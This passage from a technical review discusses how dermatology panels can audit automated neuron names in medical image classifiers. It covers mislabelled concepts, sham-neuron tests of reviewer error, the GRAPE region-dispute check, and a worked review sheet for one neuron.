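None of these experiments deliberately varied the errors in concept labels. The 2024 melanoma study came closest, by accident. Its list of signs included "melanoma simulator", a label for a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images chose it for most of the harmless moles. The researchers kept every sign that any annotator selected for an image, so this person's choices became part of the training data. "Melanoma simulator" then became the system's most common explanation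 for a harmless mole.

Many participants didn't agree with the overused label. When clinicians and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the signs they gave overlapped with a mean Dice score of 0.46, compared with 0.23 when both diagnosed a harmless mole. For melanomas, clinicians trusted the system more when its signs matched their own, with a correlation of 0.23, but for harmless moles the correlation was −0.1. Chanda and colleagues suspect the overused label was responsible, because a person would be unlikely to make that mistake.

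The clinicians could notice this error because it kept recurring and the label was odd. A segmenter that marks lamp reflections as white streaks also repeats its error, but "white streaks" is an ordinary term that dermatologists expect to see. The accident is therefore little evidence of whether clinicians would notice plausible mistakes. It does show how one annotator can influence an entire set of explanations. The annotators also knew each lesion's diagnosis, which can bias their choice of signs.

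A direct experiment would keep the photograph and the diagnosis the same and change only the label. Each clinician would see a correct label, a plausible wrong label, an overly general label, or no label, assigned at random. Detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 70% to 80% would take about 290 answers per version, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Thirty dermatologists judging 40 photographs each would give 300 answers per version.

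### What carries over to a review panel

The accuracy figures in *Fool Me Once?* don't apply to a panel reviewing neuron names. Participants in the study spent between 36 and 43 seconds on an X-ray, while a panel reviewer can compare many photographs for one neuron and notice when a name fits only some of them. A treating doctor can also reach the right diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the explanation, but a panel is judging the name itself and has no diagnosis to rely on instead.

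The tendency to accept a suggestion probably carries over to concept labels. The dermatologist who checked SkinCon's labels accepted almost all of them, and lay raters gave the vague name "bird" a good score for specificity. Both checks show how readily a reviewer may accept an existing label, though neither tested deliberately wrong ones.

An error can affect every future patient if a panel accepts a wrong name for a shortcut neuron, but only one patient if a treating doctor accepts a wrong explanation, and in that case other tests may still reveal it.

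### Four ways a label can mislead a reviewer

The most dangerous wrong names are probably the plausible ones. Suppose neuron 212 of the invented classifier is named "streaks". The photographs that activate it most are mainly melanomas with a ruler, and some of those melanomas have streaks. A dermatologist who looks for streaks will find enough to accept the name. Photographs of harmless moles with a ruler would reveal the mistake, because they would activate the neuron even without streaks.

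A name that is too general, such as "mole" for a neuron that detects pigment networks, is harder to reject because the images that activate the neuron do show moles. The reviewer also needs to see moles that don't activate it to have a reason to think a more specific name exists.

When a neuron has no name, reviewers have no label to disagree with. If the report lists 300 named neurons and puts the unnamed ones in an appendix, reviewers will probably spend their time on the named ones. Unnamed neurons that strongly affect the melanoma score should therefore appear in the same list, with the same number of images and a blank space for a name.

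The name can also describe something in the photograph other than the region that activates the neuron, as when a neuron that responds to rulers is named "blue-white veil". A reviewer who sees only the name and a photograph with a veil will accept the name. Outlining the active region makes the error obvious, which fits the finding that text misled people less when it was shown with a heatmap.

### Ways to help reviewers catch errors

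Each name should come with photographs, and which ones are chosen matters more than how many. The eight with the highest activation show most clearly what the neuron responds to. Eight with moderate activation show whether the name still fits, and eight similar photographs with low activation help expose a name that is too general. Every photograph should appear both plain and with an outline. The dermatologists who advised Chanda and colleagues said that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion, so the system drew outlines instead.

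The sheet should also give the measured error rates of the automated labels in plain terms. "Of ten photographs marked as showing streaks, about three do" is clearer than a sensitivity and a specificity. But a number alone may not make people more careful. In the 2024 melanoma study, the system displayed a certainty level for each prediction, yet clinicians' trust in it was virtually the same when certainty was high (6.95 out of 10) and when it was low (6.96). It would be safer to withhold an unreliable label and ask the reviewer to name the neuron unaided.

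An "unsure" option lets a doubtful reviewer avoid accepting or rejecting a name. The auditor should count "unsure" answers separately, because counting them as acceptance would hide the doubt. If both dermatologists are unsure about a neuron's name, it shouldn't appear in the report as a finding.

In blinded naming, two dermatologists look at the images separately and write down what the active regions have in common before they see any automated name, so the name cannot influence their descriptions. The dermatologists in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues similarly described differences between images in their own words. Free descriptions take longer to compare, since one person may write "brown mesh" and the other "reticular pattern", but a third dermatologist can decide whether they mean the same thing.

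Asking reviewers for evidence against a name may also help. The review describes a study in which ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust more appropriate. In another study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies were small, and neither concerned neuron names. Still, a panel could easily ask reviewers to find the worst-fitting photograph before they accept a name.

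### Measuring how often the panel is fooled

An auditor can measure a reviewer's errors with sham neurons, which are sets of expert-labelled photographs presented as if they had activated a neuron. The outlines on the photographs have to be as coarse as real activation maps, or the reviewer will recognise the fakes. The auditor gives half of the sham neurons the right name and the other half a plausible wrong one.

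Suppose a dermatologist accepts 18 of 20 right names (90%) and 8 of 20 wrong ones (40%), and also accepts 75% of the names of the real neurons. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives the share of real names that are right:

(0.75 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.70

The estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 wrong names. The true acceptance rate for wrong names could be anywhere from 19%, which would make the share of right names 79%, to 64%, which would make it 42%. More sham neurons would narrow the range, but even 20 would be enough to identify a reviewer who accepts nearly everything.

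### Letting the clinician dispute a region

A reviewer may accept a label in general but object to it in one region. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system in which a doctor draws a box and names the finding inside it to correct the model. The system first checks whether its own reading agrees with the doctor's.

For each finding, GRAPE has 100 prototypes, vectors that represent typical patches of an X-ray with that finding. It divides the image into a grid and measures how similar each cell is to the prototypes. If μ_k(i, j) is the average similarity of a cell to finding *k*, the score for the box B is

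s_k(B) = Σ μ_k(i, j) / |B|

where the sum runs over the cells in the box and |B| is their number. The system warns the doctor if another finding scores more than 0.05 above the one the doctor named. If a doctor drew a box and wrote "effusion", and the scores were 0.52 for effusion and 0.61 for infiltration, the difference of 0.09 would trigger a warning.

Khanbayov and colleagues tested the check without doctors, by giving some correct boxes the wrong name. The first two rows of the table come from a tuberculosis dataset in which only two findings had boxes, and the other rows come from a dataset with 14 findings.

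| Dataset and setting | Wrong names caught | False alarms on right names |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, default | 85.1% | 16.4% |
| Tuberculosis, strict | 44.5% | 3.4% |
| 14 findings, default threshold | 92.1% | 73.1% |
| 14 findings, strict | 17.9% | 4.6% |

The default setting for tuberculosis includes an extra filter that suppresses some warnings, and the researchers chose it on the same images they used to test it, so 85.1% may overstate the check's performance. As with rare signs, false alarms would outnumber useful warnings if mistakes were rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 boxes had the wrong name, there would be about 156 false alarms and 43 useful warnings. With 14 findings, the check either flags most correct names or misses most wrong ones, and it would probably do no better with the 41 terms of the invented vocabulary.

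GRAPE uses the model to question the doctor's judgment, but an audit panel could use the same kind of box to check the model. The dermatologist draws a box around a region and names it, and only then does the software list the neurons most active there with their automated names. If the dermatologist has written "hair" and the software lists a "streaks" neuron, a second dermatologist reviews the disagreement. The auditor shouldn't use the box to retrain the classifier at this point, because the panel would then be changing the system it is supposed to judge.

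### A review sheet for one neuron

Suppose neuron 87 of the invented classifier responds to pigment network. The masks yield the name "mole" and the image–text scores yield "pigment network". The auditor adds "streaks" as a deliberately wrong name and sends the sheet to two dermatologists, who complete it in order and can't change earlier answers.

| Step | What the sheet shows or asks | Dermatologist A | Dermatologist B |
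|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 photographs that activate the neuron, plain and with outlines, and 8 similar ones that don't. What do the outlined regions share? | "brown mesh" | "net-like lines" |
| 2 | Do any of the 8 photographs without activation show it too? | no | one, faintly |
| 3 | Does the name "mole" fit? | too general | too general |
| 4 | Does the name "streaks" fit? | no | unsure |
| 5 | Does the name "pigment network" fit? | yes | yes |
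| 6 | Draw around any outlined region that your chosen name doesn't explain. | none | crossing hairs in two photographs |
| 7 | The segmenter finds about 60% of the pigment network in checked photographs. Do you want to change your choice of name? | no | no |
| 8 | Is this a sign of melanoma, a possible shortcut, or neither? | depends on whether the network is irregular | depends on whether the network is irregular |

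The sheet omits how much neuron 87 affects the melanoma score, because knowing it could influence the dermatologist's answer to step 8. If each sheet takes four minutes, reviewing the 60 undecided neurons and the 50 whose names changed in the noise test would take each dermatologist just over seven hours.

The auditor records the name "pigment network" with a note about the hairs, and checks whether erasing the hairs from those two photographs lowers the neuron's activation. Many harmless moles have a regular pigment network, and only an irregular one points to melanoma, so the auditor also compares the neuron's activation on photographs of regular and irregular networks before listing the concept as a clinical sign.
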